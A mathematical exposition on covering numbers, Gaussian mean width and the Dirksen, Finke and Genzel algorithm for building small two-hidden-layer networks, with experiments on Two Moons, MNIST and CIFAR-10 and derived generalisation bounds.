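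The integral depends on how much of the class lies near the boundary. If two cubes of side 1 face each other across a flat gap of width δ, the integral is close to ∫ u^(−d) du from δ to 1, which is (δ^(−(d−1)) − 1)/(d − 1). Adapting the radius therefore removes one power of 1/δ.

If the two classes are balls of radius 1 in d dimensions, separated by a small gap δ at their closest point, the gap at sideways distance s from that point is about δ + s². Only a patch of width about √δ is therefore near the boundary, and the covering number grows like δ^(−(d−1)/2). If the classes are instead two cones that almost meet tip to tip, the gap widens in proportion to the distance from the tip, and the covering number grows only like log(1/δ).

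For δ = 0.01, and without factors that depend only on the dimension, the counts are as follows.

| Cover | Growth | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radius | δ^(−d) | 10⁴ | 10²⁰ |
| Adaptive, flat boundary | δ^(−(d−1))/(d−1) | 10² | 10¹⁷ |
| Adaptive, two round balls | δ^(−(d−1)/2) | 10 | 10⁹ |
| Adaptive, two cones tip to tip | log(1/δ) | 5 | 5 |

The missing factors can be large. Using a quarter of the distance as the radius multiplies each count by roughly 4^d, which is about a million for d = 10, so even the two cones would need millions of balls. Adaptation helps most when few points are near the boundary, but adaptation alone doesn't stop the count from growing exponentially with dimension. That requires data with fewer effective dimensions. If the classes lie on a surface of dimension k < d, k replaces d in these estimates.

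Yu and colleagues prove that their cover needs at most about (6.2d/δ + 1)^d balls if the data lie in the d-dimensional unit cube and the classes are at least δ apart. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, that limit is about 10³⁸. They also prove that for some distributions the number of balls must grow exponentially with d.

### An algorithm that finds the balls

Dirksen, Finke and Genzel use mutual covering to analyse an algorithm that builds a network with two hidden layers to fit a given training set. If the algorithm finishes, the network labels every training point correctly. The cover appears only in the proof that the network is small, and the algorithm never computes it.

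The algorithm builds the first layer by drawing random neurons one at a time, with weights and biases distributed as in the 2022 network. It stops when, for every pair of a red and a blue point, at least one neuron outputs 0 for the red point and a positive number for the blue one. A single neuron does this for a given pair with probability at least of order δ/λ. By the union bound, a constant times (λ/δ)·log(N/η) neurons are enough for N training points with probability at least 1 − η. For any two finite, disjoint classes, the algorithm eventually stops with probability 1.

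For the second layer, the algorithm picks a red point p at random and builds a detector for it, a neuron that fires for p but for none of the blue points. The score of an input x is the sum of the outputs of the first-layer neurons that output 0 for p. The score of p is therefore 0, and every blue point has a positive score because at least one of these neurons separates it from p. The detector fires if the score of x is below the lowest score among the blue points.

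The detector for a red point p usually fires for nearby red points too, so they don't need their own. The algorithm removes all the red points for which the detector fires, picks another red point at random from the rest, and repeats the process until none are left. The last layer adds up the detectors' outputs, and the network classifies a point as red if at least one detector fires and blue otherwise.

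The region in which a detector fires is close to a ball. With threshold neurons, the score of x is the number of hyperplanes that have p on their zero side and x on the other side. If λ is large compared with the data, the average score is proportional to the distance between p and x. For 10,000 neurons and λ = 10, it is about 200 times the distance. Suppose the blue point closest to p is 0.5 away and scores 100. A red point 0.3 away scores about 60, which is below 100, so the detector fires for it. Scores fluctuate randomly by about 10, so a red point 0.48 away could fall on either side of the threshold. As the number of neurons and then λ grow without limit, the region approaches the ball around p that touches the closest blue point.

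This is a neural version of the older class cover problem, which is to find a region that contains all the points of one class. *Parameter Free Clustering with Cluster Catch Digraphs (Technical Report)* (2019) describes an approach that expands a ball around each point of the class until it reaches the closest point outside the class. A small subset of these balls then serves as the cover. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel's algorithm chooses its subset at random, and each detector's threshold sets the size of its ball.

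### At most one detector per ball

Suppose a mutual covering has M⁻ red balls and M⁺ blue balls. Consider a red ball of radius r whose centre is at distance D from the blue class, and suppose the algorithm picks a point p in it. Every red point in the ball is within 2r of p, and every blue point is at least D − r from p. If the detector's region were an exact ball touching the closest blue point, it would contain the whole red ball whenever 2r < D − r, or r < D/3. The algorithm would then remove every point in that red ball and never pick from it again, so it would need at most M⁻ detectors.

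A finite number of random neurons gives an irregular region, so the proof needs the smaller radius with the logarithm. It also has to cope with all the points of a ball at once. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel's main theorem assumes that the centres of the two classes are at least δ apart, that the radii obey the 2024 rule, and that λ is at least of order R. If the first layer has at least on the order of

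(λ/δ)·log(2M⁻M⁺/η) + λω

neurons, then with probability at least 1 − η the second layer needs at most M⁻ detectors. The quantity ω measures how spread out the data are within the balls, relative to their distance from the other class.

This bound on the number of detectors does not depend on the number of training points, because a larger sample from the same two regions fits into the same balls. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel also prove that for infinite classes with such a covering, some network of the same size labels every point correctly.

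Adaptive radii reduce the second layer much more than the first. In the line example with λ = 1 and η = 0.01, ignoring the constants and ω, going from 199 balls per class to ten lowers the limit on the second layer from 199 to 10. The number of neurons needed in the first layer falls only from about 1,590 to about 990, because it grows logarithmically with the number of balls, though it also grows like 1/δ.

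The choice of which class to call red can matter a lot, because in the bound M⁻ limits the second layer directly while M⁺ appears only inside a logarithm. Consider a small ball around the origin of a 100-dimensional space, surrounded by a thin sphere of radius 1. Covering the sphere with balls of radius 0.25 may take as many as 12¹⁰⁰ of them, but the logarithm of that number is only 248. If the inner ball is the red class, one detector is enough. If the sphere is the red class, the theorem's limit on the number of detectors is enormous, although the algorithm never uses more detectors than there are red training points.

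### Data that need many detectors

No limit lower than M⁻ detectors holds for all data sets. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel prove this with red and blue points that alternate along a line. For M⁻ = 5, the red centres are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the blue centres are halfway between them. Any further points lie close to a centre of their own colour.

A detector's score never decreases along a straight line away from p. If a neuron outputs 0 for p and a positive number for some point on the line, its weighted sum increases in that direction, so its output cannot fall further out. A blue point between p and another red point therefore scores no higher than that red point. Since the detector fires only below the lowest blue score, it cannot fire for that red point. Each group of red points needs its own detector, whichever hyperplanes the algorithm draws. The proof covers every activation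 function that never decreases, is 0 for inputs up to 0 and is positive for inputs above 0, including the ReLU.

Two parallel lines of points, one red and one blue, are easier to separate than the interleaved classes in this example, because a single flat surface is enough. But if each red point is closer to a blue point than to any other red point, a ball around a red point that stops before the first blue point contains only its centre, so the cover needs one ball per point. When Dirksen, Finke and Genzel ran the algorithm on such data with 2,000 first-layer neurons and λ = 1, each detector fired only for its own point. A small mutual covering is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a small network.

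Other shapes may suit such data better. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel cite Lee, Mammadov and Ye (2024), who cover the data with polytopes, which have flat sides, and show how to turn a known cover into a network. Their methods for finding such covers gave small networks that nearly fitted MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the methods don't guarantee the size of the network or the quality of the fit.

### Comparison with worst-case memorisation

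Most earlier theory was about a network's memorisation capacity, the largest number N such that the network can fit any N points with any labels, usually under some condition on the points, such as a minimum distance between them. The network must grow with N to do this. For example, a threshold network with W parameters has VC dimension at most of order W·log W, so it cannot fit arbitrary labels on more points than that.

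In *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, Yang and Yang (2026) construct ReLU networks that fit any N points in the unit ball that are at least δ apart, with labels from C classes. The width W and depth L can vary as long as W²L²·log W is of order N·(log(1/δ) + log C). Ignoring logarithms, the product of width and depth is about √N, or 1,000 for a million points. Their lower bounds show that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors when log(1/δ) is of the same order as log N and C is not too large.

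Mutual covering always gives some guarantee for a finite sample, because each point can have its own ball of radius 0. M⁻ is then the number of red points, so a million points, half of them red, may need 500,000 detectors. The best worst-case result for threshold networks that Dirksen, Finke and Genzel cite needs only about √N + 1/δ neurons, ignoring logarithms. Their algorithm is much worse on arbitrary labels, and they leave open whether a modified version could match the worst-case results.

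If the local term ω is small, which result is better depends on whether M⁻ is smaller than √N, since both contain a term of order 1/δ. With ten red balls, the covering result is better for samples of more than about a hundred points, and its advantage grows with the sample size. With a million red balls, it is better only for samples of more than about 10¹² points.

Yu and colleagues also proved that, for each distribution whose classes are separated by a positive distance, some fixed number of parameters is enough to fit a sample of any size. In their proof, they select a limited number of training points whose neighbourhoods contain all the others, then build a network that is correct throughout those neighbourhoods. They do not know how to compute the smallest sufficient number of parameters for a given distribution.

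### Experiments on synthetic data

In their experiments, Dirksen, Finke and Genzel used only threshold neurons. They fixed the width n of the first layer and the range λ in advance instead of drawing neurons until all the pairs were separated. The network could then fail to fit the data, and they measured how often it succeeded over repeated runs.

The first experiments used Two Moons, a standard test set of two interleaved half circles in the plane, with 500 points per class and results averaged over 250 runs for each setting. With λ = 0, every hyperplane passes through the origin, and no tested width was enough to fit the data. For λ larger than the radius of the data, the width needed grew in proportion to λ, as the theorem predicts. The best λ was somewhat smaller than the radius. Where the network almost always fitted the data, the width of the second layer was much smaller than the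 number of points and hardly changed. In plots, the regions where the detectors fired were roughly circular, extended to the other class, and became rounder as n increased.

To test whether the network stops growing, they drew larger and larger samples from the Two Moons distribution with λ = 1 and averaged over 100 runs. The first-layer width needed for a given success rate increased up to about 800,000 points and then stayed constant, as did the first-layer width needed to keep the second layer at a given size. Two Moons adds Gaussian noise to the half circles, so points can, very rarely, lie far from their own half circle. The classes therefore have no strict minimum distance, and the result is evidence only for the sample sizes tested.

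The number 800,000 is large for such a simple two-dimensional problem. The theorem limits the size of the network once the balls are fixed, but it doesn't give the number of sample points needed to reach every part of the two regions.

### Experiments on images

Dirksen, Finke and Genzel first tested the network on telling two digits apart in the 70,000 images of MNIST, with n = 5,000, λ = 0.5 and 25 runs for each sample size. As the number of images grew, the width of the second layer levelled off for 1 against 9 but grew almost linearly for 1 against 8. For most of the other pairs they tried, the width did not level off completely either.

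They offer two explanations. MNIST may be too small to show the levelling off, since even Two Moons needed about 800,000 points. The classes may also overlap because of noise, which would violate the assumption of a minimum distance between them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. More data would reveal the levelling off if MNIST is too small, but not if the classes overlap, because new images near the overlap would keep requiring new balls.

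For all ten digits, every class shared the same first layer, and each digit had its own set of detectors to separate it from the other nine. The narrowest first layer that fitted the data had λ = 0, the value that failed on Two Moons. The smallest angle between any two MNIST images, as seen from the origin, is about 0.17 radians, compared with 0.0000024 for Two Moons, so hyperplanes through the origin can separate the images efficiently. But the second layer was narrowest at λ ≈ 0.5, perhaps because detectors with λ = 0 fire in wedges that start at the origin, while larger values of λ give rounder regions.

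The second layer was relatively wide, partly because its width is the sum over ten separate problems. CIFAR-10, whose colour images have 3,072 dimensions, was harder. Over 10 runs for each setting, λ = 0 again fit the data best, and λ of about 0.25 gave the narrowest second layer. However, the second layer was still very wide relative to the number of images, so the detectors grouped few images together.

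Widening the first layer well beyond the point where the network fitted the data kept shrinking the second layer on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some of the excess detectors therefore come from having too few random hyperplanes, which makes the regions irregular. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel also question whether Euclidean balls suit images. Shifting a digit by a few pixels can move it far in Euclidean distance without changing its label, so images that look alike to a person may need separate balls.

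## When is mean width a better measure of size than a covering number?

A covering number counts the balls that a set needs, whatever the set looks like inside each ball. A ball of radius 0.1 counts once whether it contains a thin ten-dimensional sheet of images or a solid lump in all 784 pixel dimensions. Gaussian mean width does depend on this difference. For a set X of points in d dimensions, it is

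w(X) = E [ largest value of ⟨g, x⟩ over all x in X ],

where g is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product of g and x, and E is the average over draws of g.

When d is large, a Gaussian vector in d dimensions has length close to √d and a uniformly random direction. The width is therefore about √d times the average distance the set extends from the origin in a random direction. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) lists two properties that make the width easy to work with. Shifting the whole set doesn't change the width, because the shift adds the same random number to every inner product and that number averages to zero. Replacing X with its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it, doesn't change the width either, because for each g the largest inner product over the hull occurs at one of the original points.

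Here are the widths of four sets in 10,000 dimensions.

| Set | Mean width |
|---|---|
| Unit ball | 100 |
| Unit ball of a 10-dimensional subspace | 3.1 |
| Vectors of length at most 1 with at most 10 non-zero coordinates | about 11 |
| Convex hull of the 20,000 signed coordinate vectors | about 4.0 |

The width of the unit ball is the average length of g. For the unit ball of a 10-dimensional subspace, it is the average length of ten coordinates of g, after a rotation. For the sparse vectors, the best x is non-zero only where g has its ten largest entries in absolute value. The width for vectors with s non-zero coordinates is √(s·log(ed/s)) up to a constant factor, and this formula gives 8.9 here. Signed coordinate vectors have a single entry of +1 or −1, so the width of their hull is the average of the largest absolute entry of g, which is at most √(2·log 2d), or about 4.45. This hull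 has full dimension and reaches a distance of 1 along every axis, but in a random direction it reaches only about 0.04.

To estimate the mean width of a finite data set, one can draw a few dozen Gaussian vectors, find each vector's largest inner product with a data point, and average the results. Finding the smallest cover is much harder. Mean width also applies to function classes: if X is the set of output vectors that the networks in a class produce on the training sample, then w(X) divided by the sample size is the Gaussian complexity that Pinto and colleagues bound. The examples in this section are sets of data points.

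### From width to covers

Sudakov's inequality uses the width to limit the covering number:

log N(ε) ≤ C·w(X)²/ε²,

where C is an absolute constant. To see why, choose points of X more than ε apart, as in the volume argument for the unit ball, until no more fit. The N chosen points give a cover of radius ε, so N is at least N(ε). Their inner products with g are Gaussian numbers, and the difference between any two of them has a standard deviation above ε. By a comparison theorem of Sudakov's, which *Majorizing Measures for the Optimizer* (2020) reviews, larger differences mean a larger expected maximum. We can therefore compare these numbers with N independent Gaussians of standard deviation ε/√2, whose differences have a standard deviation of exactly ε. The expected maximum of the independent numbers is about (ε/√2)·√(2·log N) = ε·√(log N). The width is at least roughly this large, which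 gives the inequality.

The table compares this estimate, with C set to 1, with the direct count k·log(3/ε) for a set of dimension k.

| Set | ε | Limit on log N from the width | Limit on log N from the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull of signed coordinate vectors, k = 10,000 | 0.5 | 64 | 17,918 |
| | 0.1 | 1,600 | 34,012 |
| | 0.01 | 160,000 | 57,038 |
| Ball in a 10-dimensional subspace, k = 10 | 0.5 | 38 | 18 |
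| | 0.1 | 951 | 34 |
| | 0.01 | 95,100 | 57 |

For the hull, the width gives a far better estimate than the dimension until the radius falls to about 0.02, but for the ball the dimension is better at every radius. At ε = 0.01, Sudakov's inequality bounds log N by about 10,000k for a k-dimensional ball, whereas the direct count gives 5.7k. The inequality is this loose for the ball because it has to hold for every set of a given width, including hulls whose log N grows almost like 1/ε² over a long range of radii. Log N grows the same way in the norm-based covers of Bartlett and colleagues.

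### From covers to width

Dudley's inequality goes in the other direction and uses covering numbers at every radius:

w(X) ≤ C·∫ √(log N(ε)) dε,

where the integral runs over all ε > 0. The proof, known as chaining, reaches each point x through a series of ever closer approximations: the nearest centre in a cover of radius 1, then the nearest in a cover of radius 1/2, then 1/4, and so on. The inner product ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the contributions of these steps. At radius ε the steps have length of order ε, and there are at most N(ε)·N(ε/2) of them. The largest contribution at that radius is therefore of order ε·√(log N(ε/2)), and adding up the radii gives the integral.

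For a k-dimensional unit ball, Dudley's integral gives about 1.4√k before the constant, which is the right order. For the convex hull of the signed coordinate vectors, it gives order (log d)^(3/2), but the true width is of order (log d)^(1/2). The bound is therefore too large by a factor of order log d, and log d is about 9.2 in 10,000 dimensions. *II. High Dimensional Estimation under Weak Moment Assumptions* (2020) gives the probability simplex, the hull of the unsigned coordinate vectors, as another hard case for Dudley's integral. In statistics, the hull of the signed vectors appears as the set of coefficient vectors whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In that setting, *Generic chaining and the l1-penalty* (2012) found that Dudley's bound adds a redundant logarithmic factor, provided that the paper's estimate of the covering numbers is tight.

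The loss comes from taking the worst point separately at each radius. Michel Talagrand's generic chaining takes the worst point only once, after adding up the costs. Choose finite sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, where Xₙ has fewer than 2^(2ⁿ) points, so that the limits are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Let dist(x, Xₙ) be the distance from x to the nearest point of Xₙ. The two bounds are

generic chaining: largest value over x of Σ 2^(n/2)·dist(x, Xₙ),

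Dudley: Σ 2^(n/2)·(largest value over x of dist(x, Xₙ)).

The factor 2^(n/2) is the square root of the logarithm of the number of points, up to a constant. The quantity γ₂(X) is the smallest value of the generic chaining sum over all choices of the sets.

Consider the points in the hull with j coordinates equal to ±1/j and the rest equal to 0, which have length 1/√j. The logarithm of their number is of order j·log d when j is much smaller than d, so Xₙ can include them all once 2ⁿ reaches that size. Until then, the origin can approximate them at a distance of 1/√j. The terms of the sum grow geometrically up to that n, so the sum is of the order of its last term, √(j·log d)·(1/√j) = √(log d), for every j. In Dudley's sum, a different j is the worst case at each n, and each n adds another √(log d). There are about log₂ d of these terms, which produces the extra logarithm.

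Talagrand proved in 1985 that γ₂(X) and w(X) agree up to absolute constants, as *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) recounts. The original proof used majorizing measures and did not show how to construct them. Around 2000, Talagrand replaced them with the sets Xₙ. The hard half of the theorem is that these sets can be chosen so that the sum defining γ₂(X) is at most a constant times w(X). *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016) gives a short proof of this half using Sudakov's inequality.

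Covering numbers cannot replace γ₂ in general. Van Handel (2015) notes in *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity* that two sets can have comparable covering numbers at every scale and very different widths. Good sets Xₙ are difficult to find, however, so van Handel still uses covers, but shows that for a convex set it is enough to cover a thinner subset at each step. For the hull, these subsets contain only vectors with few non-zero coordinates, and the bound has the correct order √(log d). But if we shift all the vertices slightly in the direction of the all-ones vector, the subsets are no longer thin and the bound returns to Dudley's (log d)^(3/2), although the true width is still of order √(log d).

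Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Gaussian Width of Convex Sets via Integral Decompositions*, avoid the sets Xₙ altogether. They prove an exact formula for closed convex sets that contain the origin:

w(X) = ½·∫ E‖P_ν(g)‖² dν,

where the integral runs over all ν > 0 and P_ν(g) is the point nearest to g in the set X shrunk by a factor ν. The unit ball is an easy check. The nearest point in a ball of radius 1/ν has length ‖g‖ or 1/ν, whichever is smaller. The integral up to ν = 1/‖g‖ is ‖g‖, the rest of it is also ‖g‖, and half the total is ‖g‖, whose average is the width. The bounds that Pathak and Zhivotovskiy derive from this approach are sharp for the hull and for ellipsoids, another case in which Dudley's integral is too large.

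### The width of one piece

A localised mean width is the width of the part of a set that lies in one small region. Suppose that N balls cover a set X inside the unit ball and cut it into N pieces. Then

w(X) ≤ (largest width of a piece) + √(2·log N).

For each piece, the largest inner product with g is a random number whose mean is the width of that piece. Because every point has length at most 1, this number differs from its mean by about 1. The largest of N such deviations has mean at most √(2·log N). Dirksen and colleagues use this bound, without the explicit constant, in their 2022 work on random networks.

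The bound adds a term for the number of pieces to the width of the widest piece. A million pieces contribute only 5.3. If each piece has radius 0.1 and lies in some 10-dimensional plane, its width is at most 0.31, so the whole set has width at most 5.6, even in 10,000 dimensions. If the pieces are instead solid balls of radius 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions, each has width 10. A solid ball in d dimensions has width of order 1 only if its radius is about 1/√d.

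### Separating two sets with one random hyperplane

Mean width determines how likely a random neuron is to separate two whole sets. Suppose a red set and a blue set lie inside the unit ball, and a neuron has Gaussian weights and a bias drawn uniformly between −λ and λ. The neuron separates the sets if its weighted sum is larger for every blue point than for every red point and its bias puts the threshold between the two ranges of sums.

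Suppose that a unit vector u separates the two sets, so that every blue point is at least μ further along u than every red point. Write g as s·u plus a part perpendicular to u, where s is a standard Gaussian number. For any blue and red pair, the difference in weighted sums is then at least s·μ plus a contribution from the perpendicular part. Over all pairs, that contribution can be as low as about −(w(red) + w(blue)). The neuron ranks all the pairs correctly if

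s > (w(red) + w(blue))/μ,

and the chance that a Gaussian number exceeds a large value v is roughly exp(−v²/2). The sum of the widths, squared, therefore appears in an exponent. If μ = 0.5 and the widths add up to 2, then s has to exceed 4, which happens about once in 32,000 draws. If the widths add up to 4, then s has to exceed 8, and the chance is about 6 in 10¹⁶.

Dirksen and colleagues prove a bound of this form by a different route. They first project the d-dimensional space onto k random dimensions. With k of order w²/μ², where w is the sum of the two widths, the projection changes the differences between red and blue points so little that the sets stay separable. A random direction in k dimensions is close enough to a separating one with probability of order exp(−Ck), up to logarithms in the exponent. The original dimension d drops out, and w²/μ² takes its place. With t at least of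 order w + 1 and λ at least of order t/μ, the theorem gives a probability of at least

(t/λ)·exp(−C·(t²/μ²)·log(4/a)).

The factor t/λ is the chance that the bias lands in the gap, and t is also the margin between the weighted sums and the cut. Here μ is defined more strictly, as the smallest distance between the two sets times the smallest cosine of the angle between u and a line from a red point to a blue one. For two single points, the chance of separation has no exponential factor, which is why the first layer of the 2022 network separates only the centres of the balls.

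### A sphere around a small ball

After the first layer of the 2022 network, each red piece is separable from the entire blue class. For each red piece, the second layer needs enough neurons that fire on the whole piece and output 0 on all blue points. If a single neuron does this for a given piece with probability p, then by the union bound about log(N/η)/p neurons are enough for all N red pieces with probability 1 − η. This number grows logarithmically with N and, through 1/p, exponentially with the square of the widths.

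This leads to the most general theorem of Dirksen and colleagues. Let w₁ be the largest width of a red piece and w₂ the width of the entire blue class. The width of the second layer is then, apart from smaller factors,

exp( C·(w₁ + w₂ + λ)²·(λ⁶/δ⁸)·log(λ/δ) ) · log(N/η).

After the first layer, the margin is of order δ²/λ and the data have a diameter of order λ, so μ in the stricter definition is only about δ⁴/λ³. The exponent contains 1/μ², so it has high powers of λ and δ.

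This asymmetry helps most when one class is a sphere and the other is a small ball inside it. Let the red class be the unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions and the blue class a ball of radius 0.01 around its centre. The blue class has width 0.01 × 100 = 1. Covering the sphere may take up to 300^10,000 balls of radius 0.01, but each piece has width at most 1. The layer grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pieces, which is about 57,000. As the dimension d increases, with the radii kept at about 1/√d, the exponent stays constant and the layer grows like d·log d.

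If we swap the colours, the blue class is the sphere, with a width of 100, and the exponent grows in proportion to d. As the previous section explained, the 2024 algorithm needs the small ball to be the red class.

The constant part of the 2022 bound is far too large for practical use. For δ ≈ 1 and λ = 3, with C set to 1, the exponent is about 20,000 for the favourable choice of colours, so the layer width has thousands of digits in any dimension. With the colours swapped, the exponent is about 8.7 million at d = 10,000.

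### Counting the hyperplanes that preserve distances

A related question is how many random hyperplanes are needed to estimate the distance between any two points of a set X by counting the hyperplanes that separate them. The hyperplanes form a uniform tessellation with error τ if, for every two points of X, the fraction separating them is within τ of their scaled distance. Each point can then be compressed into a string of bits, one per hyperplane, from which we can recover distances. Plan and Vershynin introduced the question in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations* (2011). For sets on the unit sphere and hyperplanes through the origin, they proved that on the order of w²/τ⁶ hyperplanes are enough, where w is the mean width of X, and conjectured that the right number is w²/τ². For w = 4 and τ = 0.1, the proved bound is 16 million hyperplanes and the conjectured number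 is 1,600, ignoring constants.

Dirksen, Mendelson and Stollenwerk (2022), in *Sharp estimates on random hyperplane tessellations*, studied general sets and hyperplanes with random biases between −λ and λ. They proved that

λ²·log N(θ)/τ² + λ·w_θ²/τ³

hyperplanes are enough, up to constants. The radius θ is slightly smaller than τ, and w_θ is the mean width of the set of all differences between points of X at most θ apart. The bound uses a covering number at a single radius and mean width below that radius.

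The covering term comes from a union bound over the N(θ)² pairs of centres. For each pair, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the fraction of hyperplanes that separate the two centres.

The width term controls the step from a centre c to another point x in its ball. With m hyperplanes, this step causes an error of order τ only if it crosses at least about s = mτ/λ of them. Around s hyperplanes have biases that put their cuts within τ of c, and any step may cross those. To cross many more, the step has to change the weighted sums of about s other neurons by at least τ each, so the squares of these changes add up to at least sτ². But over all x in the ball and all choices of s neurons, the sum of squares is at most of order

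w_θ² + θ²·s·log(em/s).

Both terms therefore need to be below sτ². The width term requires m ≥ λ·w_θ²/τ³, where two powers of τ come from the squared change and one from s. The other term requires θ to be at most about τ/√(log(eλ/τ)). The radius rule for mutual covering in the 2024 paper has the same square root.

Dirksen, Mendelson and Stollenwerk also proved lower bounds that match, up to logarithmic factors. For a finite set of N points, a random embedding into bits needs at least on the order of log N/τ² bits in general. For convex bodies, their method needs at least on the order of λ·w_τ²/τ³ random hyperplanes. This disproves the natural extension of the conjecture to general sets, because a body can keep most of its width when we cut it down to a small radius. If we cut the unit ball in 10,000 dimensions down to radius 0.1, its width falls from 100 to 10. The width of the hull of the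 signed coordinate vectors falls only from 4.0 to about 3.0, because points with many small entries are already close to the origin. Bodies that keep nearly all their width need on the order of w²/τ³ hyperplanes, or 16,000 in the example above.

Dirksen and Strachan (2025), in *A resolution of the Gaussian hyperplane tessellation conjecture on the sphere*, resolved the spherical case for Gaussian hyperplanes by constructing a set on the sphere for which w²/τ³ of them are both necessary and sufficient. They placed a flat set on a small, nearly flat part of a sphere in one more dimension, so that results about general sets carry over. Their result shows that w²/τ² Gaussian hyperplanes are not always enough, although they are for some sets, such as the intersection of the sphere with a subspace. Plan and Vershynin's original conjecture also allowed other arrangements of hyperplanes, and the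 construction does not settle that version.

### The local term ω

The 2024 algorithm of Dirksen, Finke and Genzel needs a weaker form of this property. A detector works for a whole red ball if few of the first layer's hyperplanes pass between the ball's centre and its other points, compared with the number that pass between the centre and the blue class. The permitted error is therefore proportional to the distance D from the centre to the nearest centre of the other colour, and it differs from ball to ball. Putting D in place of τ in the width term gives λ·w²/D³ for each ball. The largest value over all the balls, without λ, is

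ω = max w(piece)²/D³,

where the piece is the part of the class inside the ball. The width of the first layer contains λω as well as the logarithmic term from the previous section. That term is proportional to λ/δ instead of λ²/δ² because the counts only have to be correct to within a constant factor.

Consider a ball of radius 0.02 at distance D = 0.1 from the other class. If its data lie in a 10-dimensional plane, w² is at most about 0.0038 and the ratio is at most 3.8. If they fill all 784 pixel dimensions of MNIST, the ratio is 313. If the ball contains a single data point, the ratio is 0. A covering number has the same value in all three cases.

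Even with adaptive radii, ω depends on the gap δ between the classes. For k-dimensional data, a ball whose radius is proportional to D has a width of order D·√k, so its ratio is of order k/D. The balls closest to the boundary determine ω, which is at most of order k/δ. For vectors with at most s non-zero coordinates, this upper bound is of order s·log(ed/s)/δ.

Even if the data have no low-dimensional or sparse structure, ω is at most of order log(N)/δ for N points. For the 70,000 images of MNIST, log N is about 11, so this bound is about 11/δ, compared with 784/δ from the number of pixels. But log N grows with the sample size, so a bound that holds for every sample size has to come from the dimension or sparsity of the data.

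## How does a cover of the data become a guarantee on new data?

If two classes of points have a small mutual covering, a small network can fit them. But fitting a sample doesn't by itself guarantee anything about new data, since a network can also memorise random labels. A bound on the test error needs some further property of the fitted network, such as a large margin, a small number of parameters, or a way to rebuild the whole network from a few training points.

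### The margin after two random layers

The two random layers of Dirksen and colleagues' 2022 network transform the data so that a flat surface separates the classes. A support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat surface with the largest margin, can then learn one from N training examples. If the transformed data lie in a ball of radius ρ and the classes have margin μ, the SVM's test error is at most of order ρ/(μ√N), however many neurons the layers contain. The margin must hold for every point the distribution can produce, so the separation theorem has to apply to infinite classes as well as finite samples.

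With its constants set to 1, the theorem guarantees

μ = λ²/(ρθ), where ρ = (λ/δ)⁴·(α + λ) and θ = exp( (α² + λ²)·(λ⁶/δ⁸)·log(λ/δ) ).

The number α is the sum of the two classes' mean widths. In the easiest case, each class is a single point and α is 0. If the two points are 0.5 apart, the smallest bias range λ that the theorem allows is about 1.44. The exponent is then 2.07 × 8.92 × 256 × 1.06, or about 5,000, and the guaranteed margin is around e^(−5000). Since ρ is about 99, the SVM bound falls below 1 only for samples of more than 10^4350 examples. A hyperplane separates the two original points with a margin of 0.25, so nearly all of the loss in margin comes from the theorem. Wider classes increase the exponent, to about 14,700 when α is 2.

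The theorem gives only a lower bound on the margin, and the actual margin may be much larger. Dirksen and colleagues expect that a better proof could improve how the exponent depends on δ and λ. For a particular data set, we can also train the SVM and measure its margin, but then the guarantee doesn't use the cover.

### The number of parameters

The 2024 algorithm of Dirksen, Finke and Genzel builds a network whose number of parameters W is at most of order

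R·(d + M⁻)·( log(2M⁻M⁺)/δ + ω ),

whatever the number of training points. The network's VC dimension is at most of order W·log W, so if W stays fixed while N grows, the VC bound on the generalisation gap shrinks to zero.

For two classes in the plane with R = 1, δ = 0.1, ω = 20 and ten balls per class, W is about 880 and the VC dimension about 5,900, ignoring constants. The VC bound on the generalisation gap is 0.81 for 60,000 examples and 0.27 for a million. Sharper versions for networks that make no training errors drop the square root, which tightens the bound for large samples.

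This argument needs a mutual covering of the classes' whole support, meaning every point the distribution can produce. A covering of the sample alone is not enough, because it may need more balls as the sample grows, and if W grows in proportion to N, the bound never improves. However, no finite sample can confirm that a covering of the support exists. For the MNIST digits 1 and 8, the second layer was still growing at the largest sample size.

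Without this condition, we can still bound the test error of a network whose size we learn only after building it. We assign a failure probability of η/(W(W+1)) to each size W. These probabilities sum to η, and splitting η this way adds only about 2·log W alongside the VC term. But the number of parameters is often too large for the bound to be useful. For a pair of MNIST digits, the first layer alone had 5,000 neurons with 784 weights each, or 3.9 million weights, for roughly 14,000 images. Counting these weights makes the bound unnecessarily loose, because the algorithm draws them at random and never adjusts them to the labels.

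### Two training points per detector

If we draw the first layer without looking at the data, specifying the second layer takes very little information. A red point determines which first-layer neurons a detector adds up, and the blue point with the lowest score sets its threshold. Two training points therefore determine a detector, and k = 2m points determine a network with m detectors.

A classifier determined by a few training points satisfies a sample compression bound. Such a bound follows from Dirksen, Finke and Genzel's construction, though they do not state it.

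Fix k positions in the training sample, for example the 3rd, 17th and 40th points, and the role that each point plays. The points in these positions determine a classifier, and the other N − k points are independent of it. If this classifier has a test error above ε, it labels all the other points correctly with probability at most

(1 − ε)^(N−k) ≤ exp(−ε(N − k)).

The algorithm chooses the positions after seeing the data, so we need a union bound over all possible choices. There are at most N^k ways to assign positions to k roles, and at most N values of k. The probability that any classifier of this kind has a test error above ε and still labels all the other points correctly is therefore at most N·N^k·exp(−ε(N − k)). Setting this equal to η and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

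test error ≤ ( k·log N + log(N/η) ) / (N − k)

for every classifier that k of the N points determine and that is correct on the rest. For η = 0.05, the bound is as follows.

| Detectors | Points needed, k | Bound, N = 10,000 | Bound, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.24% |
| 50 | 100 | 9.4% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 400 | 39% | 4.6% |
| 500 | 1,000 | above 100% | 12% |

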